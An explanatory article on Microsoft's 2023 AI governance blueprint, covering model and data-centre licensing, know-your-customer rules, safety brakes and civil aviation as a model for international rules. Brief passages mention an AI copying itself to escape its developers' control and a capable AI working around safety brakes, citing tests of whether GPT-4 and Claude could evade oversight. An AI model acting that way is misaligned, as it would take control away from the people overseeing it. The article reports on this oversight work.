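# Microsoft's 2023 AI governance blueprint and its models for international AI bodies

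## Microsoft and the debate over governing AI in spring 2023

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper of 25 May 2023, proposed that governments license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models and the data centres that run them. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, wrote the foreword and presented the plan in public. Over the next year, Smith and Microsoft looked to international institutions as possible models for AI governance, chiefly those for civil aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics and climate science. In 2025 the company's public arguments shifted towards national competitiveness and infrastructure, and in 2026 Smith again called for binding global safety rules. Other people, including one who later joined Microsoft, made similar proposals in the same period, and later summaries often merge the proposals.

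### Models, compute and licences

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to reduce its errors on those examples. A language model is trained on stretches of text to predict what comes next. Developers used to train a separate, smaller model for each job, such as translation, on examples that people had labelled for that job. A general-purpose model (or "foundation model") learns from billions of pages of text and can then summarise a speech, search legal files or write computer code. The best known in spring 2023 was GPT-4, from the San Francisco company OpenAI. Microsoft called the few most advanced models of this kind "highly capable" and wanted governments to license only those. Others call them "frontier models".

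Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. To a first approximation,

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain a hundred trillion operations a second would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI did not publish the figure for GPT-4 when it released the model. Regulators are interested in compute because outsiders can estimate it from the chips, buildings and electricity before the model exists. Microsoft called compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, because better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less computation.

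A licensing regime makes an activity illegal without prior permission from the government, which can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw that permission. Registration is much lighter because a company must tell an authority what it is doing but does not need permission to do it. The publicly accessible national registry of high-risk AI systems that Microsoft supported would have worked this way.

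An assessor certifies a product or organisation by confirming that it meets a written standard. The certificate has legal force only if another rule requires it, for instance as a condition of sale, in which case it is close to a licence. In the weakest form of certification, the supplier vouches for itself. Microsoft wanted companies selling critical AI systems to the US government to attest that they followed the AI Risk Management Framework, guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

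Voluntary commitments are the lightest form of AI governance, with no statute behind them. The Biden administration obtained a set of these from seven leading AI companies in July 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### Microsoft's stake in GPT-4

OpenAI developed GPT-4, but Microsoft had paid for much of the work and owned the machines. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when it put in $1 billion and agreed to supply the computing power for training. It invested again in 2021. On 23 January 2023 it announced a third, "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", which kept its cloud business, Azure, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (Microsoft, 2023). The two companies remained legally separate. OpenAI (2023) stressed in its own announcement that it was still a capped-profit company, which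 limits its investors' returns, and that a nonprofit still governed it.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a supercomputer in a Microsoft data centre just west of Des Moines, Iowa. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, and only OpenAI could use it. By Microsoft's account, it was among the world's five most powerful supercomputers when it opened in 2020. Microsoft announced the machine that year but refused to say where it was. Smith disclosed the location only in late May 2023, when he said GPT-4 "was really made in Iowa", according to *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023).

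Running a trained model takes a lot of specialised equipment, though less than training it does. GPT-4 ran in Azure data centres in several countries, and Microsoft sold access to it through the Azure OpenAI Service. Customers' programs sent text to the model over the internet and received its answers, but the customers did not get a copy of the weights. Microsoft also built OpenAI's models into its own products, including the search assistant Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

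Engineers call this arrangement a technology stack, with data centres at the bottom, models in the middle and applications on top. Microsoft had business at every level. A licensing requirement for data centres would apply to it directly. One for models would apply first to OpenAI, but Microsoft's ability to keep selling its most important new service would also depend on it. Any rule on applications would apply to Bing Chat and Copilot.

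### From GPT-4 to Hiroshima

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT made the technology familiar to the public. An open letter soon called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful, and had about 27,000 signatures by mid-May. On 4 May, according to Tom's Hardware, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. President Biden stopped by and said that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, according to the White House readout (2023). Officials also asked the four companies to act in line with the NIST framework, and Microsoft wrote its May paper partly as a reply. Altman testified on licensing before the Senate on 16 May. A few days later the leaders of the G7, a group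 of seven large democratic economies, met in Hiroshima and set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for their officials to discuss generative AI and report back by the end of the year, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards*. Microsoft's paper appeared the following Thursday.

### Altman's testimony

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the prevailing methods in AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the hearing, appeared the same day.

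Altman described his plan most clearly when Senator John Kennedy demanded two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards in the form of tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape its developers' control. Independent experts would audit the results, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the sole judge.

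Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models the law would cover. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest to define, though the agency would have to raise or lower it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents, but admitted that this was harder to write. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licence. When Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that labelling generated images doesn't require a licensing agency, Altman replied that the scheme was for later and more powerful systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human mental work).

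Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from a commission that also regulates how it is built. Altman accepted the comparison, and Marcus had already asked for a cabinet-level body. Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, under which existing authorities apply strict rules to dangerous uses of AI, for example in elections, but do not regulate the underlying technology.

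The weakness of that approach is that the models are general-purpose. Hirono observed that the same system will write a joke for one user and material for electoral fraud for another, so a regulator who looks only at uses may find it hard to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones in advance. Montgomery replied, fairly, that harms were already happening and that existing agencies could act on them without waiting for Congress to design a new one. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could at least imagine a need for a specialised agency, she conceded that she could.

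Several people at the hearing doubted that an agency would work. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that companies would "run circles" around a regulator that lacked money and scientific staff. Senator Josh Hawley expected regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it supervises, and preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus feared a form of capture in which rules would be so burdensome that only the largest companies could meet them, yet would do little to improve safety. Altman answered that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that start-ups and open-source developers should face lighter rules.

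Nine days later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licensing. The fear of regulatory capture applies fairly strongly to Microsoft. Much of the cost of obtaining a licence is the same for small and large companies, and Microsoft could absorb it easily. In *Microsoft*, an article for Fortune, Kahn (2023) drew attention to open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. They do not know who their users are, so they could hardly carry out the customer checks that Microsoft proposed. Renting out data centres was also a large part of Microsoft's business, and if the law requires advanced models to run in licensed data centres, many developers will have to rent space in one.

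Commercial interest alone does not explain Microsoft's position very well. Microsoft wrote that a licensed operator need not be a giant cloud company and that developers could qualify with their own facilities. Google also had models, data centres and applications, yet its policy paper of the same month did not ask for a new agency. The effect on competition would depend largely on the threshold. If governments set it high, the rule would affect only the leading developers, as Altman intended. But Kahn noted that open-source models could in many cases already mimic the abilities of the large ones, and a threshold based on capability would cover such a model just as it became a serious rival.

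### Four institutions and two outsiders

A national licence does nothing about models from other countries, as Senator Dick Durbin objected at the same hearing, and the witnesses and senators began to reach for international precedents. Marcus wanted something like CERN for AI safety, Altman cited the IAEA, and Senator Christopher Coons brought up the UN's climate panel. OpenAI's founders followed with a written proposal for an IAEA-like body within days. The Carnegie Endowment dates to the following months a wider round of suggestions, with the IPCC and ICAO among the models. Since the four names recur throughout the later debate, they need a short introduction:

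- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets common aviation standards, which states then apply and enforce.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert material to weapons.
- CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states jointly fund and use.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science for governments and does no research of its own.

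At Microsoft, Smith took up such comparisons. He was a lawyer who had been the company's general counsel before becoming its president, and he spoke for it on public policy. The best-known proposal for an IPCC of AI came from outside the company, in October 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-wrote it, had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and was running Inflection AI, a start-up with its own chatbot. Eric Schmidt, another co-author, had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and had then chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. He held no post at Microsoft, and Suleyman did not join the company until March 2024, when he became head of its consumer AI business.

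## May 2023: the plan to license AI models and data centres

Smith presented *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May 2023 at Planet Word, a museum of language in Washington. Members of Congress and civil society groups were in the audience, according to CNN (2023). (Kahn placed the speech at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, which took place the same week.) The document runs to 42 pages. Smith's foreword and the first part deal with public policy, and the second part describes how Microsoft governs AI inside the company. The policy part has five points:

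1. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, above all the NIST framework, and use their buying power to spread them.
2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure should have safety brakes.
3. The law should follow the technology stack, with different duties for applications, models and data centres.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academics and nonprofits should get access to computing power.
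5. Governments, companies and nonprofits should work together on the problems that AI brings, such as faked videos.

Smith called the third point, which contains the licensing scheme, the most substantive. The safety brakes also depend on this scheme, because AI that controls infrastructure would have to run in a licensed data centre. Microsoft offered the whole plan for discussion and expected every part to need further work. It firmly recommended some of the obligations and raised others only as possibilities worth considering.

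### Applications, models and data centres

Under Microsoft's plan, a company's duties would depend on which part of an AI service it runs. Microsoft divided the technology stack into five levels but proposed rules for only three.

Microsoft thought that existing law was mostly enough for applications. A bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, for example, even if an AI system makes the decision. Courts and agencies would need to learn how to examine such systems. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would need specialists who can judge the use of AI in clinical trials. Microsoft quoted Google's policy paper with approval on this point, and IBM could have agreed too. IBM disagreed with Microsoft about the next layer. CNN reported that IBM repeated its case for relying on existing agencies in an op-ed on the day of Smith's speech.

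Microsoft wanted new law and a new agency for highly capable models. One reason was that developers could not fully predict what these models would do. Some abilities had appeared only in large models, and developers had sometimes discovered a model's limits only after users tried it. The other reason was that safety depended on standards that American developers had imposed on themselves. Microsoft expected that some future developers would underestimate the dangers and that others would use AI as a weapon.

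The data-centre licence is mainly a means of enforcement, since a regulator can find and inspect a large facility more easily than software. Microsoft compared the idea to regulating telecommunications networks.

Smith acknowledged in his speech, which Microsoft released as a podcast, that "we fit in at every layer".

### The model licence

The developer of a highly capable model would have to:

- notify the agency before a large training run
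- assess the model's risks, especially any dangerous or breakthrough capabilities
- have its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release
- go through several checkpoints along the way
- restrict deployment according to the level of risk, and according to how well users and regulators can manage the risk that remains
- monitor the model after release, to confirm that the safeguards work and that people stay in control.

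Smith said in his speech that a licensed developer should also report problems to the government as they come up. He wanted the agency to decide quickly, so that licensing would not slow innovation.

Microsoft was unclear about when a developer would need a licence. In its chart, the developer meets safety and security requirements before release and then gets a licence to deploy the model "for permitted uses". But the body of the paper refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model. Smith's speech is closer to the chart, since he talked about informing the agency of the tests before deployment.

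If only deployment needs a licence, a developer can lawfully train a dangerous model after just giving notice. It can then keep the model on its own servers, where a thief might copy it or employees might misuse it. If training needs a licence as well, the agency has to decide before anyone can test the model, based on the developer's plans and experience with earlier models. The list of requirements fits either reading, because advance notice is compatible with both.

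Microsoft (2023) restated the scheme in a list of fourteen voluntary commitments dated 19 July. It now said licensing was meant to secure the benefits of highly capable models and keep the models away from "bad actors". It also described the checkpoints a little more fully, as stages at which experts would test the model. Microsoft promised to write a safety plan before training any such model of its own, and to have outside experts test the model before release. It promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's published test results for OpenAI's models, which were the ones it sold.

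### Compute or capability

Microsoft wanted the licensing law to cover only the few models at the frontier and leave most existing models alone. GPT-4 was probably among those covered, because Microsoft used it as its example of the new class and wrote of "today's highly capable AI models", though it did not say so outright. Altman, by contrast, had told the Senate that the models of 2023 did not need a licence.

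Microsoft proposed starting with a licensing threshold based on training compute and replacing it "in short order" with one based on capability. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that training a model able to help design a biological weapon takes compute C, and that better algorithms halve this amount every year. A threshold fixed at C covers the first such model, but after three years a developer can train an equally dangerous one with C/8 and needs no licence. The agency could keep lowering the threshold, but this would bring a growing number of harmless models under it.

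In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, credited Microsoft with proposing such a scheme and worked out how it might operate. They recommended that the government periodically reassess any compute threshold in consultation with industry.

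A capability threshold would cover models that are very good at things that matter for safety and security, and models with new abilities that people need to understand before going further. The threshold would not become outdated when algorithms improve. However, regulators would first have to agree on the list of abilities and find reliable tests for them, which Microsoft acknowledged needed more research.

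Capability thresholds also have a timing problem, which Microsoft did not discuss. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a developer can't use a capability threshold to decide whether to notify the agency before training. Forecasting the model's abilities is hard because, as Microsoft itself observed, they can appear unexpectedly. An agency would probably have to keep a compute threshold for advance notice even after adopting a capability threshold for release. In July Microsoft described either kind of threshold as appropriate and still thought capability more durable, but it no longer mentioned starting with compute.

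### The data-centre licence and KY3C

To get a licence, the operator of an AI data centre would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and might also have to show that it complies with export controls. Microsoft did not define safety architecture, though the term presumably includes the equipment for applying safety brakes.

The chart and the text also differ on which activities a data centre needs a licence for. The chart lists "training and deployment" of powerful models, while the text lists "testing or deployment". "Testing" may be a mistake for "training", since the next sentences are about the facilities where developers build models. Taken literally, though, the text would exempt a data centre that only trains models, and the regulator would lose its best chance to notice a new model.

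The scheme also addresses a loophole in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, as Egan and Heim pointed out, and American compute providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim did not want a complete ban on such rentals. They argued that renting is easier to control than selling, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

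Once licensed, an operator would have to protect the models on its machines from theft and attack, and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator. It could help enforce export controls. It would also have to maintain a safety brake for infrastructure systems and, in some cases, identify the people using a model.

The duty to identify users comes from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to verify their clients' identities, assess the risk they pose and watch their transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft's KY3C extends the principle to cloud, customers and content. A developer must know its cloud, which in practice means training and running its models only in licensed data centres. The company that deals directly with a customer must know that customer, at least for sensitive uses. This company might be the developer, the seller of an application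 or the data-centre operator. Microsoft left open which of them should collect and keep the information.

"Know your content" means that the public should be able to tell when an AI system has made a video or a recording, or has altered a genuine one. Microsoft thought that labels would need new laws. That week it announced a service that labels AI-generated images and videos with information about their origin. Such labels are useful against deception, but the principle has little to do with banking and plays no part in the licensing of models or data centres.

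Microsoft also suggested, as "one possible approach", that data centres report any use of compute large enough to be a major training run. The regulator could then investigate. Such reporting is technically fairly easy because compute providers charge by the chip-hour and, as Egan and Heim noted, can convert chip-hours into operations. The ten thousand chips in the earlier illustration would appear on a ninety-day bill as 21.6 million chip-hours. From this the provider can calculate the total, about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without looking at the customer's data or code.

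The US Commerce Department later drafted similar rules, but only for foreign customers, whereas Microsoft's May 2023 plan did not distinguish between foreign and domestic customers. According to Lawfare, the department's proposal would require cloud companies to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to try to identify the real owner of each account. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models, including how much compute each customer expected to use and when the training would start and end. The proposal also covered resellers, since a customer could otherwise hide behind an intermediary.

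### Safety brakes

Microsoft wanted AI systems that control electricity grids, water supplies, emergency services or city traffic to have safety brakes, which would let people slow or stop them. It took the idea from the lift. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform at the New York World's Fair and cut the cable, and his new brake caught the platform.

The government would first define which systems need a brake. Most AI in these industries would not, for example a program that answers customers' questions for a power company. As a starting point, Microsoft suggested systems that:

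- take decisions or actions affecting large networked systems
- process or direct physical inputs and outputs
- operate autonomously or semi-autonomously
- pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

Microsoft joined these criteria with "and", so a system apparently has to meet all four. None refers to training compute or the model licence. A small model that runs a water system could therefore need a brake even though its developer needed no licence to build it. Microsoft's own pledge in July was narrower, covering only infrastructure systems that use a highly capable model.

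Developers would have to design the brake into the system. The system should detect and avoid unintended consequences, and must be able to disengage or shut down if it starts behaving in unintended ways. Operators would test and monitor it regularly. Microsoft also wanted it to be "provable" that humans can remain in control at all times. This is a very demanding standard for software of this kind, and Microsoft did not explain what would count as proof.

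The infrastructure operator would control the first brake. In Smith's example, a power company could slow the model down or turn it off if something went wrong. A second brake, in the data centre, would work separately in case the first one failed. Microsoft did not discuss how the grid would run after someone used a brake. Stopping a lift is nearly always safe, but stopping an AI that controls a grid is safe only if human controllers or conventional software can take over at once. Staff who have relied on AI for years may be out of practice.

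Microsoft did address another objection, that a sufficiently capable AI system might anticipate what people will do and work around the brake. It replied that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could evade human oversight and had found that neither was capable enough. Microsoft recognised that this answer applied only to the models of 2023 and used the point to argue for licensing, since somebody would have to run such tests on every new frontier model. The reliability of the brakes therefore depends on the quality of those tests.

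### A worked example

Suppose the whole scheme is US law and the agency uses a compute threshold. Norwood, an imaginary developer, wants to train a model above the threshold and rents the machines from Calder, an imaginary compute provider. Norwood then builds the model into a control system and sells the system to an electricity grid operator.

Before training, Norwood notifies the agency and checks that Calder has a data-centre licence. On the stricter reading of the scheme, Norwood also needs its own licence at this stage. Calder verifies Norwood's identity and confirms that it has whatever licence the law requires. Once training starts, Calder reports the large use of compute. The agency can compare this report with Norwood's notice, and if it gets a report without a notice, it knows that somebody is training a large model in secret.

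Norwood assesses the risks, and its staff and outside experts test the model. The agency then decides whether Norwood may deploy it, and for which uses. The rules on infrastructure also apply because of the sale to the grid company. Norwood has to build a brake into the control system, the grid company has to test it, and Calder has to maintain the second brake.

| Company | Licence needed | Main duties | Who checks |
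|---|---|---|---|
| Norwood (developer) | Model licence | Advance notice, risk assessment, testing, monitoring, first brake | The agency and outside testers; Calder confirms the licence |
| Calder (compute provider) | Data-centre licence | Security, identifying customers, possibly reporting large compute use, second brake | The agency; Norwood confirms the licence |
| Grid company | None, unless it runs the system in its own data centre | Obeying existing law, testing the system, using the first brake | Government; Norwood or Calder confirms its identity |

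### Where the scheme leaves gaps

Calder can check less than the table might suggest. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a compute provider can probably tell from billing records and basic data on how the hardware runs whether a customer is training a large model or only using one, and how much compute the job has taken. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hoped that new techniques would eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets. Until then, Calder can confirm the size of the training run, but the agency has to rely on Norwood and the outside testers for everything about safety.

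The mutual checks also depend on Norwood and Calder being independent of each other. Microsoft's plan allowed developers to run their own licensed data centres, in which case the same company would carry out the training run and report it. Heim and colleagues wanted a compute provider's duties to cover internal use as well, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. But a company's report on itself is a weaker check than a report from another company. Such ties were common in 2023 and 2024, when the most advanced AI work took place at the largest data-centre companies or in close partnership with them. Under the scheme, for example, Microsoft would have checked on its own partner, OpenAI.

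Norwood could also try to avoid detection by training for a month with each of three providers and moving the weights from one to the next. In the calculation above, each provider would supply 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and perhaps none would reach the reporting threshold. Egan and Heim thought that providers would have to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent evasion, which would require guidance on what antitrust law lets competitors share. Training outside the big data centres would be even harder to detect. Kahn mentioned a start-up called Together, which proposed to train large models on spare computing capacity, including people's laptops.

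The grid company could more easily buy a control system based on a smaller model, which no agency would have reviewed before its release. The safety brakes and the licensed data centre would still be compulsory, so the infrastructure rules give some protection where the model licence does not apply. But they cover only systems that the government has designated. A hospital or a bank that used the same model would be subject only to the existing law for its industry.

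In practice, another company may buy access to Norwood's model over the internet and write the control software itself. That company would presumably have to build the first brake, although it has no access to the model's weights and may know little about the tests. Norwood might not know that its model was going to control a grid, and Microsoft had not settled who would be responsible for asking.

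The paper also specifies no penalties, no deadline for the agency's decisions and no procedure for withdrawing a licence, so legislators would have had to write these. The omission is fair for a first proposal, but the burden on a small developer depends a good deal on such details. GeekWire remarked that few companies facing a licensing programme could match Microsoft's nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI.

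### Other countries

If Norwood trained its model abroad, the American agency would receive neither the advance notice nor Calder's report. Microsoft accepted that national rules would not be enough. It set three goals for a licensing regime: to make highly capable models safe and secure, to keep information moving between licence holders and their regulator, and to provide "a footing for international cooperation" between countries that share safety and security aims.

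Its main reason was that it is "currently trivial to move model weights across borders". Weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. A licence to train a model in Iowa therefore gives the United States no control over a stolen copy on a server in another country. The security conditions for data centres are the main protection against such a theft, so they are more important than they first appear. Other countries would also need similar rules for their own data centres.

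Heim and colleagues reached the same conclusion about supervision by compute providers. They expected AI developers to move to places with weaker oversight unless many countries adopted such supervision. But they also saw that other governments might hesitate, because the largest providers are American and a foreign ministry may not want to rent computers from a company that reports on its customers to the US government.

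Microsoft did not describe how governments would cooperate, say whether a licence from one country would be valid in another, or propose an international agency. Its 42-page blueprint does not mention ICAO, the IAEA, CERN or the IPCC, and it mentions aviation and nuclear power only as industries with long experience in safety engineering. The international bodies it named were the G7, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, whose recommendation on AI ethics Microsoft was helping to promote in Latin America, Spain and Portugal. Microsoft also praised the Christchurch Call of 2019, in which governments and technology companies agreed to act against the online spread of terrorist violence after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in New Zealand.

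The nearest thing to a shared institution was a plan for academic computing. A US government task force had recommended a National AI Research Resource to give university researchers computing power and data. Microsoft supported it and wanted to open it to universities in Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union and other like-minded countries. In his speech, Smith called for an "international AI research resource", with democratic allies sharing the costs and benefits. The resource would have had no part in licensing models or inspecting data centres.

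## June 2023: civil aviation as a model for international AI rules

Smith said more about international cooperation five weeks later, in a keynote speech at a conference on AI in Europe, held in Brussels on 29 June 2023. The European Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, two weeks earlier and was negotiating the final text with the member states. Foo, who covered the speech for Reuters, described it as a repeat of Smith's May message in Washington. The written version, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023), repeats the five-point plan but ends with a section on international rules that goes well beyond the May paper.

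### A voluntary code that contains licences

The AI Act was still some years from taking effect, and Smith wanted an interim solution. He proposed that the EU, the United States and the other G7 members, together with India and Indonesia, agree on shared principles voluntarily. Two efforts were already under way. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council had announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies at the end of May, and the G7 had started the Hiroshima process. Smith supported such codes even if they were non-binding at first. He thought an international code should:

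- build on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies
- give developers a way to attest that their systems meet internationally agreed standards
- provide for mutual recognition, so that a system certified as safe in one country also counts as safe in another.

Smith cited ICAO as a precedent for mutual recognition. He wrote that because of its common safety standards, nobody has to refit an aeroplane in mid-flight between Brussels and New York.

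Smith also wanted safety brakes, licences for highly capable models and obligations for data centres to be "key elements" of a G7 code, which signatory states would incorporate into their national systems. A state could decline to sign, but once it had signed and passed the laws, companies there would need a licence for such models. This was much stronger than the code that the Trade and Technology Council had announced, which companies were free to ignore. The code that the G7 agreed in October 2023 was also voluntary for companies. It was addressed to developers and had no licensing requirement.

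Smith proposed new agencies in a single sentence, saying that high-risk AI systems "could require additional international regulatory agencies", for example on ICAO's model. He did not say how many there should be, who would join them or what powers they would have. By high-risk systems he meant those in critical infrastructure, such as transport, electricity and water, and those that could seriously violate fundamental rights or do other significant harm. This category depends on how people use a system and differs from the class of highly capable models, for which the Brussels text suggests national licences under a common code but no international agency.

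Smith drew the comparison more broadly when he talked to reporters that week. According to Kahn's *The atom bomb or the airliner?* (2023), he particularly favoured civil aviation as a way to think about governing AI internationally. He said testing aircraft during design and monitoring them in service was very similar to what people were discussing for foundation models.

Kahn noted that the comparison with aviation was reassuring. Altman and Marcus had compared AI to nuclear power, which brings mushroom clouds to mind, whereas most people are comfortable with airliners. But he saw a drawback for Microsoft. Almost every country accepts the aviation standards, but only a handful of companies have managed to compete in selling airliners, partly because the standards are so hard to meet. When Kahn asked whether licensing would shut out open-source developers, Smith switched the comparison to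 cars, saying that everyone who wants to drive needs a licence and millions of people get one. He added that governments, not companies, would write the rules.

The model licence Microsoft had proposed is much closer to the approval of a new aircraft than to a driving licence, because it would involve testing a product rather than a person. A driving licence also costs little and takes a few weeks or months to get.

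### The reports for India and the United Kingdom

In August, Smith published *India's AI Opportunity*, the foreword to Microsoft's report for India (Smith, 2023). He reused the aviation example, this time with a flight from Delhi to New York. He again called for a multilateral framework with mutual recognition, but left out the G7 code and the new international agencies. He referred instead to India's presidency of the G20 and its chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, probably because India is not a member of the G7. Microsoft repeated the licensing plan almost word for word in the main part of the report.

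In the autumn, *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK* returned to the Brussels wording, but with the flight leaving from London. It again included the G7 code, with licences and safety brakes, and the sentence about agencies modelled on ICAO. Microsoft added the Hiroshima process by name and dropped the Trade and Technology Council, to which Britain does not belong. A highlighted quotation still promised that Microsoft would test its systems "even before the AI Act is implemented", although Britain had left the EU.

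Smith did not mention the IAEA or CERN in the Brussels text or the India foreword, nor did Microsoft in the international chapter of the British report. In these documents, ICAO was the only existing agency offered as a model for a new one. Microsoft first published a study of all these institutions in 2024.

### How ICAO works

That study, Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), includes a chapter on ICAO by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz. In autumn 1944, 52 countries sent more than 950 delegates to Chicago to plan postwar civil aviation. On 7 December they signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, which established ICAO. ICAO is based in Montreal and has 193 member states.

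The Convention leaves most of the power with the states. Each state controls the airspace above its territory. An aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and can have only one nationality at a time. That country, called the state of registry, certifies that the aircraft is airworthy. ICAO does not license aircraft, pilots or airlines.

A new standard usually begins when the ICAO Council takes up a safety problem, either on its own initiative or at the request of the Assembly, which includes all the members. The Assembly elects the Council's 36 member states for three years. The Council refers the problem to the Air Navigation Commission, whose 19 members it appoints from the states' nominees. One of the commission's 17 technical panels, which cover subjects such as dangerous goods and remotely piloted aircraft, does the research and drafts a text. Even panel experts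 who got their seats through a government are supposed to give technical advice, not represent a country. The commission then finalises the draft and sends it to the Council, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes.

Member states have three months to object. The standard becomes effective four months after the Council adopted it unless a majority, now 97 states, object. Because silence counts as consent, ICAO can change the rules for 193 countries without negotiating a new treaty each time. But governments still have to put the standard into national law, which can be slow. After ICAO adopted a standard on engine emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to go through its own rule-making procedure, including a public comment period.

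Article 33 of the Convention requires states to accept certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences from the state of registry, provided that the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Because of this mutual recognition, a German inspector does not need to re-examine the design of a Brazilian airliner that lands in Frankfurt. China has written the same condition on minimum standards into its own aviation law, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

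Under Article 38, a state may depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. This keeps the state within the law, but other countries may still turn away its airlines' aircraft if they fall short of the minimum, because the duty to recognize certificates in Article 33 covers only those that meet it. Heffernan and Schwartz think this gives a state a motive to eventually bring its rules into line with the standard.

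ICAO also audits its members' aviation laws and regulations and publishes the reports, including any significant safety concerns. Its auditors do not inspect airlines or airports, which are the responsibility of national authorities. An audit can lead to practical help. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit in the Kyrgyz Republic, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site.

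ICAO has almost no penalties of its own. The Council can rule on disputes and the Assembly can suspend a state's voting rights, but governments rarely let a dispute get that far. Stronger pressure to comply comes from countries with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audits other countries against ICAO's standards and puts them in Category 1 if they comply or Category 2 if they do not. In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. The EU blacklists individual airlines and bans them from flying there.

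Smith's example of an aeroplane that nobody has to refit in mid-flight applies to aircraft visiting a country, not to aircraft sold there. An airline that buys a foreign aircraft normally registers it at home, so its own government must be satisfied with the design and certify the aircraft. The manufacturer's country approves the design by issuing a type certificate, which other countries accept largely because of bilateral agreements. In their agreement, the United States and the EU declare their rules compatible enough for "reciprocal acceptance of approvals and findings of compliance". ICAO's standards make such agreements easier to reach, but the regulators trust each other because they know each other's work.

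### From aircraft to AI

Smith did not work out the analogy in detail. The aircraft might correspond to the model or to the finished system that a company builds around it. When Kahn asked him about European privacy law, Smith compared the model to a car's engine and the application to the car. Aviation regulation makes the same distinction. Engines have their own type certificates, and an aircraft with an approved engine still needs its own approval. On this view, Norwood, the imaginary developer from the example above, would need a certificate for its model, and the control system for the electricity grid would need another.

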